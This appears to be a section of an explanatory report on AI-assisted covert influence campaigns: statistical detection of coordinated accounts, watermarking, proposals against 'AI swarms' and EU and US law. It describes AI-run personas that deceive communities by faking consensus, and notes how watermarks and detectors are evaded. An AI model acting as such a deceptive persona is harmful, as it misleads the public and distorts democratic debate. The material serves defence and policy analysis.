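Platforms used to find many fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text. Goldstein and colleagues predicted that language models would make this harder by writing a different version of a message for each account. A model that reproduces a community's opinions could also write each version in that community's slang. Investigators therefore look for coordinated behavior, such as accounts that share the same rare links, post at the same moments or were created within the same few weeks.

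The basic test compares coincidences with what chance would produce. If two unrelated accounts post $a$ and $b$ times at random over $T$ minutes, the expected number of posts in the same minute is

$$\frac{a\,b}{T}$$

If two accounts each posted 20 times in a 30-day month, at random and independently, they would post in the same minute an average of 400/43,200, or about 0.009, times. Ten such coincidences would be very strong evidence that something links them.

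Anthropic describes a network that investigators caught in roughly this way. The network had about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X, most of them opened in June and July 2025. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had changed the tone of each article to suit readers in a different region, but that did not hide the timing, and tailoring the language with an opinion model would not have hidden it either.

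But accounts may act alike without a secret operator. Football fans post at the same time after a goal, and union members share the same appeal on the morning of a strike. People in one community also follow the same sources, which is how He and colleagues identified communities. Comparing so many accounts also produces false matches by chance. 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance would still link some 5,000 innocent pairs. Platforms need several independent signals and a human review before they remove anyone, and a way for people to appeal.

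This method works poorly against a few carefully run accounts. Someone who builds one convincing persona in one support group may leave no coordination to detect. Moderators who know the forum have a better chance of catching that person, particularly if they can ask the platform whether an account's location or history fits what its owner claims.

Detecting AI-written text is not enough to stop misuse. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. Many people also use AI to translate or proofread comments that express their sincere views. A platform that removed all AI-written comments would remove these too, while leaving up comments that paid propagandists wrote themselves.

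Labels that show where content came from work better for images than for comments. OpenAI marks the images its products generate with signed metadata in C2PA, a common industry format that can record how an image was made, and with Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. OpenAI says such tools only partly address deception about elections.

Text can carry a watermark too, but short comments leave little room for it. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two lists at each step, and the model slightly favours one list. If the lists are equally long, ordinary text of $n$ tokens takes about half of them from the favoured list. A detector that finds $g$ such tokens calculates

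$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose that a watermarked model takes 65% of its tokens from the favoured list. A 200-token text then contains 130 favoured tokens and has a $z$ of 4.2, which ordinary text would reach about once in 90,000 cases. A 25-token comment from the same model has a $z$ of only 1.5, and roughly one human comment in 15 would score as high. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

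### The proposals against AI swarms

Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues published a broader plan, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a large group of AI-run personas that keep their identities over time, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's reactions with little human help. They fear that swarms could make a fringe opinion look like a community's consensus.

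One paper proposes that platforms continuously search for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts and submit the results to public audits. Platforms would also test their defences in advance against simulated swarms of AI-controlled accounts. Users could choose to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. A network of independent groups, called an AI Influence Observatory, would collect and share evidence of attacks. The paper also proposes making fake engagement less profitable.

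How urgent this is depends partly on how capable swarms are. *Persona-prompted LLM agents* argues that its results support Schroeder's warning, because its agents predicted individual reactions better than chance, with no training and very little technical skill required. However, it did not test whether a group of agents could coordinate or change a community's opinion. The operations investigators have documented still relied on people for much of the work. Anthropic's tests of autonomous campaigns also suggest that swarms needed human direction in April 2026, but models have improved quickly since then and the tests need repeating with each generation.

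Searching for unlikely coordination can lead a platform to misidentify a protest movement as a swarm of automated accounts, and the people who run the platform may be tempted to apply that label to movements they dislike. Public audits would reduce this danger if outsiders could examine the removed accounts as well as the total number removed.

Verifying that posters are human would make it harder to run thousands of personas. It would not prove that a person wrote the comments posted under their account, and a propagandist can pay real people to lend their accounts. It could also drive away people who use forums for abuse survivors or supporters of a banned party, since they may not trust a promise to keep their names secret. Schroeder and colleagues propose making verification optional, but users would still be under pressure to verify if platforms showed unverified posts to fewer people.

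To simulate whether a swarm could fool a particular community, a platform would need simulated members who react as the real ones do. If they are caricatures, a defence that works on them may fail in the real forum. But making them realistic means building an opinion model, which is the tool whose misuse the platform wants to prevent, so the platform would have to protect it.

An observatory needs many years of funding and political protection. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three institutions behind Goldstein's framework, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. An international network would be harder for one government to close, though its members would still depend on platforms for data.

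### European rules on advertising and manipulation

The European Union regulates paid political messages more strictly than covert ones. Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and a notice of who paid for them. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU in the last three months before a vote.

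Online advertisers may use personal data to target a political message only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using special categories of data, such as political opinions, religion or health. The rules also protect people who are more than a year below voting age. National data protection authorities enforce these limits and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for breaching other duties in the regulation can reach 6% of a sponsor's or company's annual income, budget or turnover.

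These limits would stop an advertiser from running a list of Twitter users through a party classifier and sending each group a different paid message. They do not clearly stop the advertiser from using an opinion model to write one message and placing it beside articles on a certain subject, because that placement uses no personal data about the readers. The GDPR may still apply to the posts used to train the model.

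Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop political advertising in the EU before the EU's regulation of such advertising took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal removed paid political targeting from some of the largest advertising systems in Europe, but Meta said politicians and other users could still post about politics for free. Covert accounts could therefore continue as before, while honest campaigns lost a labelled and publicly recorded way to reach voters.

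The EU's AI Act covers manipulation whether or not anyone pays for it. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Since August 2025, violators have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement.

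The tests for harm and impaired judgement are hard to meet, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Significant harm from a tailored political message will be hard to prove when tailoring moves opinions by less than a point in experiments. The case would be stronger against a chatbot that posed as a fellow sufferer and encouraged people with an eating disorder to stop eating.

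The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk and sets requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts systems whose output voters do not see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. An opinion model that only ranks drafts for campaign staff may well be exempt, although its rankings could shape what voters read. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so the date may have changed.

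### American law and covert unpaid posts

American law restricts political speech much less than European law does. The First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is anonymous or false. Federal rules require disclaimers on many paid political advertisements online, but largely exempt individuals who post without payment. The United States has no general ban like Europe's on targeting political advertisements by profiling people's opinions.

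Several states have passed laws against deceptive AI-made images and recordings of candidates. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two such laws in California. In October 2026 OpenAI still listed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act among the bills it supports in Congress. The bill would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, so it would not cover a comment in which an invented nurse gives her opinion of a hospital policy.

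A few American rules apply even to unpaid posts. Foreigners may not spend money to influence American elections, and agents who do political work for a foreign government generally have to register. In 2018 prosecutors charged employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency with conspiring to defraud the United States, but most of the accused were in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts. Laws against threats, stalking and fraud also apply whether or not anyone paid for a message, and they are more useful to a harassed person than any rule on political advertising.

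A California law that took effect in 2019 goes further by forbidding the use of a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law covers accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it probably misses a person who copies a model's comments into a forum by hand. It also doesn't cover campaigns to harass a community or change its opinions if they don't aim to influence a purchase or a vote.

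European law covers more of this activity. The political advertising regulation includes messages that an organisation's own staff produce, so a party that runs fake accounts from its office may be breaking it even without buying an advertisement. Personal opinions are exempt, however, and the operators of such accounts present everything they post as personal opinion. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. It is also debatable whether a short forum comment counts as informing the public.

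All of these rules depend on finding the person behind the account. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by regulating the platform. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and in December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks related to Romania's presidential vote. Smaller platforms do not have this duty, so an independent support forum has to rely on its own moderators.
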